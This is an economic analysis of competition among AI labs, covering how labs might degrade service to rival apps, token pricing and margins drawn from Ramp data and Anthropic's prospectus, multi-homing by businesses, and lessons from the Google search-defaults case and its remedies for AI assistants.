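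OpenAI's choice therefore suggests it sees a real risk of losing customers over the cheaper tasks. A customer with $1 million committed to OpenAI can also now spend some of it on a Chinese model, so the contract still ties the customer to OpenAI as the seller but no longer to its models. In this part of its business, OpenAI profits from an agenda-setting position, much as Microsoft does with Copilot.

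### Holding back a competing app

Labs also sell their models to apps that compete with their own products. Cursor, a popular programming tool, buys Claude from Anthropic and competes with Claude Code. Besanson's paper models when a lab in this situation gains by giving such an app slower answers, less context or fewer features than its own product gets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an app competing with an AI lab's own product has 1,000 customers. The lab earns $4 a month on each of them by selling the app model access, and $10 a month on each customer of its own product. Poor service from the lab makes 100 customers leave the app, and 50 of them move to the lab's product. The lab gains $500 a month and loses $400, a net gain of $100. But if the app responds by sending the requests of 270 of its remaining customers to another lab, the first lab loses another $1,080 a month. In that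 case, the app's ability to switch labs protects it better than a promise of fair treatment would.

In Besanson's model, the lab chooses the service quality *q*_L for its own app and *q*_R for each rival's, and the gap between them is

*q*_L − *q*_R = (1/*γ*) × { *α* *m* *s*_L [(1 − *s*_L) + *s*_R] − *pρη*/*q*_R }.

The first term in the braces is the profit from winning customers. It grows with *α*, the part of an app's quality that comes from the model service, and with *m*, the lab's profit per customer of its own app. The market shares of the lab's app and of each rival are *s*_L and *s*_R. The second term is the access revenue the lab puts at risk, where *p* is the price of access, *ρ* is the probability that a rival enters the market, and *η* is how strongly entry depends on service quality. A higher *γ* makes good service more expensive. The lab discriminates when the first term is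 larger than the second.

The model assumes one lab, identical rivals and a standard formula for how users choose between apps. Real markets have at least three leading labs, and Besanson acknowledges that routers weaken the incentive where apps can switch easily. A more worrying strategy appears in a two-period extension, where the lab treats apps well until they have built their products around its model and then worsens the service. In another extension, a lab's assistant favours the lab's own tools more when users find it harder to see how it chose.

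Besanson also calculates gaps of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. These figures come from a stylised calibration rather than measurements of service, and Besanson set several of the inputs by judgement. They also do not fit the model's formula, in which the gap cannot exceed the quality of service that the lab gives its own app, *α* *m* *s*_L(1 − *s*_L)/*γ*. With the paper's values for Google (*α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and *γ* = 1), this is at most 0.08, whatever Google's market share. The company rankings therefore deserve little weight. So does the estimate that such discrimination costs society $35 to $95 billion a year, which depends on an assumed loss of roughly $8 to $25 per user.

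Direct evidence is scarce. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage would look much the same. An auditor could investigate by sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API at the same time of day for several months.

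Windsurf, a programming tool, is a clearer case of a lab refusing to supply an app. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to reserve its limited computing capacity for lasting partners. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. This sequence fits Kaplan's explanation. It does not rule out that Anthropic also wanted to help Claude Code, its own programming tool, but Anthropic kept selling Claude to other competing tools.

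Kaplan's point about computing also shows that Besanson's model omits the effect of scarce capacity. A lab with spare capacity loses revenue when it turns an app away, but a lab with a queue of customers can sell that capacity to someone else. A chip shortage therefore makes it cheaper to shut out a competitor and gives the lab an innocent explanation for doing so. Nathan Lambert, whose forecast Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects the leading labs to go further and let their API businesses decay to protect their more profitable products.

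### When common ownership helps users

A company that owns both the model and the app has no reason to discriminate against itself, and it might serve users better. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) examines this with a two-period economic model. In the first period, an app maker pays a developer for each use of its AI model and spends money adapting that model to the app's users. In the second, another developer offers an equally capable model, and the app maker can switch.

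Experience with the first model makes it cheaper for the app maker to adapt that model again, by a factor of 1 + *k* × past use, where *k* measures the strength of this learning. Technical information published by the first developer makes the second model cheaper to adapt. The first developer can therefore keep the app maker from switching by publishing less, or by charging less so that the app gains more users and its maker gains more experience with the model.

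If the first developer and the app maker merge, the fee between them disappears, so the merged firm spends more on adaptation from the start. But in the main version of the paper's economic model, the merged firm has to keep using its own AI model even if the new one would be cheaper to adapt. The table applies the paper's formulas to the parameter values in its main illustration, and the units have no meaning outside the economic model.

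| Strength of learning (*k*) | Combined profit, separate firms | Combined profit, merged | Benefit to users, separate firms | Benefit to users, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 103.8 | 71.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 103.8 | 92.8 |
| 0.18 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 103.8 | 107.7 |

A merger harms both the firms and their users when learning is weak, and benefits both at the strongest level of learning in the table. In the middle row, the firms gain about 6 per cent and the users lose about 11 per cent, so the merger would be profitable even though it makes the product worse. If the firms had stayed separate, the app maker would have switched in the second period and offered users a better app than the merged firm does.

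These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size for any real company. Nobody has measured *k* for an app such as Cursor, and the model leaves out differences in capability, which matter a lot while frontier models keep improving. It also includes only one app maker, so it does not cover a lab that mistreats other apps after a merger. Users lose less in the version where Xu and colleagues let the merged firm use the rival's model for some of its work. OpenAI's sale of Kimi in Codex and Microsoft's use of Claude in Copilot resemble this version.

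### Starting from the customers

Microsoft and Google started with customers and added models. Besanson says Microsoft has 450 million paid office-software subscriptions in companies, a base no lab can match in business software. To offer more models, Microsoft invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, made Claude available alongside OpenAI's models and built an agent called Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's technology. Besanson takes this as a sign that competition and regulators kept Microsoft from favouring OpenAI as much as it could have.

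Google already has both the models and the customers. It develops Gemini, and in April it had about 90 per cent of the world's search market, 68 per cent of browser use and more than 3 billion monthly users of its office software. If Narayanan and Kapur are right about bundling, Google needs to do less than any lab to benefit from it. Yet it has also begun to sell a rival's models. In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models and Codex would become available in Google Cloud, for customers who already work there.

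According to Narayanan and Kapur, Kshirsagar sees alliances between cloud companies and labs, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic, as the main means of lock-in. The cloud company contributes computing and customers under contract, and the lab contributes the model. The lab then doesn't have to build a sales force or a data centre, and the cloud company doesn't have to train a frontier model.

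The pairs have become less exclusive since he described them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models ended earlier this year, and that customers can now get those models from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI therefore cannot hold customers through models that its competitors also sell.

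Contracts with cloud companies can still lock customers in. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*, quotes OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, on the cloud companies' "massive loyal customer bases" and the large budgets those customers have committed. OpenAI tells Amazon's customers that their use of Codex can count towards those commitments. If the packaging manufacturer has promised Amazon $3 million over three years, it can spend part of that on OpenAI's models this year and on Anthropic's next year. Taking the same work to Google would mean paying Google while still owing Amazon the money. This makes it easier to change labs but harder to change cloud companies, so Kshirsagar may be right about the lock-in even though the alliances he had in mind have loosened.

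## Are models interchangeable, and do their prices fall to cost?

All three positions are compatible with cheaper tokens, so falling prices don't show which is right. The positions differ in what they predict for the margin, the gap between what a lab charges for an answer and what it spends to serve it. If lasting power lies in setting the agenda, equally good labs should undercut each other until that margin almost disappears, as in Bertrand's model. If it lies in frontier models, the best model should sell at a premium and earn a good margin while it leads. If the same firms will hold both kinds of power, margins on tokens may shrink, but the labs' own products should make up for it, and customers should stay even when a competitor has a better model.

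Suppose the average price of a million tokens falls from $1.00 to $0.60, and serving them initially cost $0.40. In this invented example, the gross margin could stay the same, fall by almost half or rise, depending on how the serving cost changes.

| Cause of the lower price | New cost of serving | Old gross margin | New gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the same models gets cheaper | $0.24 | 60% | 60% |
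| Labs undercut each other | $0.40 | 60% | 33% |
| Customers move to smaller models | $0.20 | 60% | 67% |

Only undercutting by competitors supports the commodity argument. When customers move to a lab's smaller models, the lab earns 40 cents per million tokens instead of 60, but that doesn't show that competitors have driven the price down to cost.

### What companies pay for a token

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from Ramp, which sells expense-management software to American businesses and can see what they spend on AI. Its figures on individual models come from customers who use its tool for managing token spending, and Ramp says this group leans slightly more towards technology firms than its main index does. OpenAI objects that the index misses its largest deals. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson: "These are not engagements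 where customers pay with a credit card." Ramp also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their AI bills, because it sells a tool for controlling them.

According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the effective price of a million tokens fell 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. The effective price is the average customers pay across the models they use, so it can fall either because labs cut their prices or because customers switch to cheaper models. Both happened this summer. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 per cent, and that Anthropic also cut prices. Meanwhile, some companies set defaults that steered employees from frontier models towards mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's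 Sonnet.

Frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September, although it was still higher than at the start of July. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts their share of spending in September at 67.7 per cent. If they supplied 45 per cent of the tokens, a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, a shift of eight percentage points would lower the average price by about 7 per cent. Yet from 1 August to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38 per cent and Anthropic's by 22 per cent. This rough calculation misses customers who may have moved from mid-priced models to the cheapest ones, but price cuts probably explain much of the fall, at least at OpenAI.

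### The slow start of Fable 5

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, took the reception of Anthropic's Fable 5 as a sign that companies had reached the limit of what they would pay for a better model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described Fable 5 as the best model ever to reach the market. It cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25 per cent of those they bought from OpenAI.

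Price may not have been the only obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions that Anthropic's prospectus discusses problems with how long the company keeps Fable's data. Microsoft leaves models with such conditions off in Copilot until an administrator opts in. A month is also a short time for a large company to approve a model.

The companies that did buy Fable paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. It accounted for 6 per cent of tokens but 11.4 per cent of spending. In July it earned about three quarters as much as Sol. Customers would evidently pay double for a better answer on some tasks, though nothing extra on many others. An average price hides this difference, and a lab with a lead can profit from the tasks where customers will pay more, even if most requests are for the other kind.

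### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic once sold to only about 9 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's index. In April 2026 it reached 34.4 per cent and passed OpenAI, which fell to 32.3 per cent. A month later, Ramp's figures for both companies were about seven points higher, which looks more like a change in how Ramp counts than real growth. Anthropic has kept its lead since, with 44.8 per cent in October against OpenAI's 40.6 per cent.

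One reading is that customers switch easily. OpenAI had the best-known name in AI and a long head start, and neither kept Anthropic out. The same could then happen to any lab, which is roughly what Evans and Garicano expect. The other reading is that customers value quality over an established name. Roytburg reports that Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, yet according to Axios, Anthropic was at one point capturing more than 73 per cent of spending among companies buying AI for the first time. If customers had thought the models equal, they would have had no reason to choose the more expensive one.

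These readings are compatible. The commodity argument holds only if customers can switch and models are equally good. Anthropic's rise is evidence that customers can switch, but also that models are not equally good. As in the 10-cent example with one better lab and competing apps, the better lab earns a good profit only while it stays better.

Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period of weaker practical quality in its models, when users disliked several versions of Opus but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled from one quarter to the next. OpenAI was cutting prices at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this growth came from better models.

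Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge was shrinking, because OpenAI was winning a growing share of tokens on price. But the gap between their effective prices grew slightly, from about 38 cents on 1 August (calculated from the percentage falls) to 42 cents in September, when Anthropic's price was 90 cents and OpenAI's was 48. Anthropic's price had already been near 90 cents in June, so its fall in August mainly reversed a temporary rise. Anthropic apparently let OpenAI take some of the cheaper work and kept its own price. A firm selling a true commodity could not do that, because it would lose all its customers.

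### Paying two suppliers

Many of Anthropic's new customers kept paying OpenAI. In October, 56.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's index paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, so at least 28.6 per cent of businesses paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI.

Multi-homing is even more common among the heaviest users. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looks at companies that use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June, 93.2 per cent of these companies also used Anthropic and 85.8 per cent used OpenAI. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business that spends on AI. Similarly, a chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) shows the share of large companies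 running three or more families of models rising from 68 to 81 per cent. Messer argues that companies should avoid depending on any one lab, and the chart shows little about how they divide their work among models.

Subscribing to two labs (multi-homing) weakens each lab's hold on a company less if the subscriptions belong to departments that never share what they learn about the models. A second subscription is mostly a waste of money if the two models do the same things equally well. Companies might keep one as insurance against outages or to bargain over price, but the simplest explanation is that they find each lab's model better at something.

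### The cheaper alternatives

The closer open-weight models come to the frontier, the more they limit what the labs can charge. Ramp puts them a few months behind, in line with the four months estimated by Epoch AI, which does not sell models. Buyers still do not treat them as nearly equal to frontier models.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on spending by large companies, found that open-source models account for 19 per cent of usage but only 4 per cent of spending. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that customers will pay for the best model, but its figures agree with those from OpenRouter. If usage is measured in tokens, companies paid about 5.6 times as much per token for closed models, and Nicolas found a ratio of 6.2 in October. Menlo's report also shows that open-source models' share of usage has risen from 11 per cent a year ago, which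 is less welcome to Anthropic.

Ramp finds far fewer users. In August only 3.6 per cent of its businesses used model-serving platforms, and Ramp thinks the share using open-weight models was even lower, because the platforms also sell closed ones. Both sources can be right if a few companies use open-weight models very heavily. For most of Ramp's customers, though, the cheap alternative to a frontier model is a mid-priced model from the same lab. A manufacturer that moves its supplier questions from Opus to Sonnet pays less but remains Anthropic's customer.

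Some of the labs' customers may be using the labs' models to help competing models catch up. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 and $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue came from distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers.

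Menlo Ventures' report also bears on the view that the same firms will hold both ends. It estimates that the labs' own programming agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while all other programming tools together grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The labs took about 70 per cent of the largest market for AI apps, though their competitors also grew. In sales of model access to large companies, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 per cent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. Google already had more customers and more computing than almost anyone, so in this case holding both ends did not make up for a model that programmers liked less.

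### Revenue and run rates

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

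A company's annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is well above the year's actual sales when the company is growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives OpenAI's revenue for July to September. Four such quarters would make $40 billion, but OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month. Both figures can be right if revenue grew by about 28 per cent a month from about $2.6 billion in July.

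Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion into $5.4 billion a month. That fits Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or an average of $5.7 billion a month. Adding about $31 billion for OpenAI in July to the $65 billion gives about $96 billion, which is also close to Todd's total.

The two companies count sales somewhat differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic books these sales gross, before the cloud companies take their cut. If the cut were 20 per cent, Anthropic would have kept about $15.3 billion of its $17.0 billion, still about one and a half times OpenAI's revenue.

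Forecasters who doubted that anyone would pay for AI were wrong. But high revenue does not refute the commodity argument, which is that profits will be low. An industry can have enormous sales and still make little profit, as airlines do.

### What happened to margins

Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus it had to publish for the listing contains the best public evidence on a frontier lab's margins. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That is a gross margin of 85 per cent, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

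Over a year, Anthropic's revenue had risen by 1,300 per cent and its cost of serving by 135 per cent, so the same margin had been only about 12 per cent a year earlier. The margin grew roughly sevenfold, when it should have shrunk if competition had been driving Anthropic's prices down to cost.

The 85 per cent figure leaves out the computing that Anthropic uses for research, which costs far more than serving customers does. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter. The 85 per cent figure is the right one for judging whether prices have fallen to the cost of serving customers. But a lab that stopped training new models would lose its lead within months, so its owners must count the cost of research when they work out what the business earns.

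Margins did fall in the third quarter. The adjusted figures in the table leave out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

| Anthropic in 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

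Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, sees a hint of pressure on prices in the amended prospectus, which says that lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This can explain only a small part of the rise in computing costs from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue. With another $600 million of revenue and the same use, they would still have been 56 per cent.

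Most of the rest came from costs. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the quarter and bought about half of it under short-term commitments. The prospectus says short-term computing costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, but doesn't give the difference. A 50% premium would by itself account for nearly the whole rise in computing's share. A shortage of computing was pushing Anthropic's costs up towards its prices, and the money went to whoever had capacity to rent. Customers were not forcing its prices down to cost. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, and TechCrunch, whose analysis Dina cites, thought the lower margin was probably temporary.

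OpenAI's accounts look much worse. It had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". But an operating loss includes research, salaries and the cost of serving hundreds of millions of free users, so we cannot tell from it whether OpenAI makes or loses money on each token it sells. An 80 per cent price cut on Luna could mean that competitors forced OpenAI to charge less, or that the model had become much cheaper to run.

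### Customers who can leave at short notice

High margins attract competitors, so how long they last depends on whether customers can leave. Anthropic's contracts often let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice, and the company warns investors that it could be forced to cut token prices. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Anthropic's own commitments, nearly all for computing, come to about $895 billion over roughly two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

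The prospectus also reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much in total. This does not prove that customers are loyal, because the figure can be high even if many have left. If ten customers each spent $1 last year, and five have left while the others now spend $18 each, retention is also 900 per cent.

Anthropic's largest customers can bargain. The top five brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 per cent each on average. Losing one of them would have cost Anthropic about $850 million in the third quarter, when its adjusted operating profit was around $2.5 billion, and it would still have had to pay most of its computing bill. Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers companies cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending that they cannot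 cancel. Some of the $600 million in lower prices and discounts may therefore have been given in return for a commitment to stay. If so, the $600 million is as much evidence of the lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur expect as of competition between equals.

Pressure on prices increased in October. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month, while businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. If these figures describe the same purchases, companies used about 28 per cent more tokens for almost the same money. The labs kept their margins only if the cost of serving a token also fell by about a fifth, which would be very fast for one month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had not changed in two months and that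 its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, grew from 4.0 per cent of Ramp's businesses in July to 6.3 per cent in October, and Kharazian expects it to put more pressure on prices.

Frontier models' share of spending still rose in the same month, from 67.7 to 69.5 per cent. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but their spending was below its summer peak. The growth came from customer support, which rose from 0.8 per cent of spending in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian thinks that cheaper and faster models will often be good enough for this work. If so, whether models are interchangeable depends on what they are used for. A programmer may keep paying extra for the best model, but a company that answers questions about late parcels can choose among several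 labs, so prices for that kind of work are the most likely to fall close to cost.

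## Do defaults and distribution decide which AI people ask?

When several models are good enough for a job, people may ask whichever assistant is already in front of them. The owner of the phone, browser or office program would then have agenda-setting power that a rival with a somewhat better model could not easily overcome. The best evidence comes from web search, where economists changed users' defaults and recorded what those users did next.

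### Paying people to leave Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with American desktop and laptop users. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was the 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 per cent of them used Google, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

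The economists divided the Google users at random into groups. The table shows what share of each group's searches went to Bing.

| Treatment of Google users | Bing's share while payment lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant change | no payment | 1% |
| Asked to choose a default and shown how to set it | no payment | 2.5% |
| Paid to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 60% | 22% |
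| Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |

Asking people to choose made almost no difference. Nearly all of them stayed with Google because they preferred it, or at least thought they did. The effort of switching can't explain the result, since the survey guided them through the settings.

Of those who switched to Bing for the money, 33 per cent kept it after two weeks of use, when the second survey asked them to choose again without payment. Among people in this group who had stayed with Bing by the exit survey, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. The first reason is a corrected mistake about quality, and the second is a new habit. Google's default position protects it against both, because people who never try Bing can neither discover that they like it nor get used to it.

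The group that switched for only two days shows the effect of inattention. Nobody reminded these people to change back, and two months later those who had accepted the offer still made 46 per cent of their searches on Bing. Among those who stayed with Bing and answered the exit survey, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38 per cent said they wanted to keep Bing.

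Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, but some cared a great deal. A payment of $1 for two weeks was enough to give Bing 31 per cent of a group's searches, and $10 raised this to 64 per cent, but $25 raised it only to 74 per cent.

The experiment also tested how much people react to quality. For half of those offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results, so the worst came first on each page. These people clicked on the top link much less often and gave Bing lower ratings, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Google users had apparently expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the extension made them.

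### How much of Google's share comes from the default

Allcott and colleagues use these results to estimate a model of the market. Leaving out payments, the share of users who choose the search engine that is not their default is

*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(Δ*q* − *σ*(1 − *δ*)).

Here *φ* is the share of people who never think about their search engine, Δ*q* is the difference in quality that users perceive between the alternative and the default, and *σ* is the one-off cost of switching. The factor 1 − *δ* spreads that cost over future periods, with *δ* close to 1 for people who care about the future. *S* gives the fraction of attentive users who prefer the alternative.

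The estimated switching cost is close to zero, but *φ* is 34 per cent. Bing handles about 11 per cent of the desktop searches made on Google or Bing in the United States. If everybody paid attention and knew both search engines, Bing's share would be 24 per cent and Google would still have 76 per cent.

If Bing became the default in every browser, the 34 per cent of users who never think about their choice of search engine would all use it. So would 24 per cent of the remaining 66 per cent, or about 16 per cent of all users, making 50 per cent altogether. This sum agrees with the gain of 39 percentage points in the paper's simulation. Users would lose an estimated $73 a year each, because many would be stuck with a search engine they like much less.

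A choice screen on Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. On computers where Bing is already the default, a choice screen might help Google, since 14 per cent of the Bing users in the experiment moved to Google when asked to choose. Allcott and colleagues also simulated a delayed choice, in which every browser starts with Bing and asks the user to choose later. In that simulation, Google's share falls by 15 points and users are about as well off as before.

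The participants were better educated than Americans in general, and people who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10. The experiment also left out phones, where changing the default may be harder. The choices it recorded are more certain than its simulations, and they show that neither trapped users nor well-informed ones fully explain Google's success. Most users choose Google when asked, but many change their minds after trying another search engine.

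### Would the same happen with AI assistants?

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI assistants, for instance by paying ChatGPT users to use Gemini for two weeks and then asking them to choose between the two. Without one, we have to judge which parts of the search engine finding are likely to apply to AI assistants.

Ignorance of the alternatives probably protects an AI default less than it protects Google. Only 6.6 per cent of the people in the search experiment made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default, whereas at least half of the American businesses that pay for AI pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Consumers may be less likely than businesses to use more than one assistant, but a default can't preserve false beliefs about an untried competitor among people who already use both.

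It could be harder to switch AI assistants than search engines. A search engine works almost as well on the first day as after a year, while a new assistant lacks the old one's memory of earlier conversations. Inattention should matter in both markets. In the setter model of politics, voters accept a bad proposal because they have no better alternative. About a third of searchers behave as if they were in the same position, even though another search engine is a few clicks away.

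The weak response to reversed search results may not apply to all AI work. A programmer notices when code fails, but someone who asks for a recipe or a news summary may not notice a mediocre answer. The assistant that comes with the phone has a large advantage for such requests.

### The case against Google's defaults

Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion for distribution in 2021, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had used exclusive contracts to maintain illegal monopolies in general search and the accompanying text advertisements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out his findings from the winning side's point of view.

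About half of all American search queries went through defaults covered by the contracts. Another 20 per cent went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded, which also use Google by default. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be allowed to set a different default search engine in Safari while still receiving a share of Google's revenue, but Google refused. Its payments to Apple reached $20 billion in 2022, and Mehta found that they also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine.

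A phone maker may have good reason to accept such a contract even if its users like two search engines equally. Suppose Google earns $30 a year from advertising to each user and a competitor earns $15. The competitor cannot offer the phone maker more than $15 per user, so Google can win with $16 and still keep $14. Google's size helps it because a search engine with more users attracts more advertising and can charge more for it.

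Mehta also found that the defaults supplied Google with data. Searches show what people want and which results they click, and Google used this to improve its rankings. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Better results brought in more users and revenue, and Google spent some of that revenue on the next round of defaults.

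Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money to build its own index of the web and could answer 60 per cent of queries from it. It closed within four years of its launch. Mehta thought this was partly because it had to rely on less efficient ways of reaching users. The case shows that a good product can fail without distribution, but Neeva also charged a subscription while its competitors were free, which probably contributed to its failure.

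Google's defence is that its partners chose the better product. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the company as saying that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" Google because it gave users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue. The field experiment supports part of this, since most people do choose Google. But it also suggests that some of them would choose differently if they had tried the alternative, and Google's contracts made them less likely to try it.

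### The remedies and Gemini

In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require choice screens or to ban payments for defaults. Google may still pay Apple to make Google's search engine the default, but Apple must be free to choose a different one for some devices or browsing modes and to reconsider every year. Google also has to give qualified competitors some of its search data and, for five years, supply them with search results and text advertisements.

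The details followed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published on 5 December with the final judgment. Google wanted multi-year contracts that its partners could leave each year. Judge Mehta required the contracts to end after one year because Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else.

The judgment also applies to AI assistants, although the lawsuit began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Mehta called generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines, and he didn't want Google to repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. The rules cover any generative AI product whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics, but not AI features that only edit photographs or sort email.

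Google asked for looser rules for Gemini that would let it offer Google Maps to phone makers only if they also distributed Gemini. It argued that this was fair because Gemini had no market power and Microsoft did something similar with Copilot. Judge Mehta found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft, and said the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to give Google equal treatment with its competitors. Google therefore may not make a product conditional on the distribution of Gemini, whether by writing the condition into a contract or by refusing to sign a contract with a company that won't distribute it.

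Google may not make Gemini the exclusive assistant on Apple's devices or in any mode of Safari. It can pay for a place there if other assistants can have one too, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. Judge Mehta also rejected a general ban on Google favouring its own products, so the judgment restricts Google's agreements with other companies more than its use of Chrome to promote Gemini.

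OpenAI could gain from the remedies. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and the small search engine DuckDuckGo as companies that already compete in search or plan to. He said they should have no trouble renewing their certification as qualified competitors. ChatGPT often searches the web before it answers, and Google's data could help OpenAI build its own index instead of relying on someone else's.

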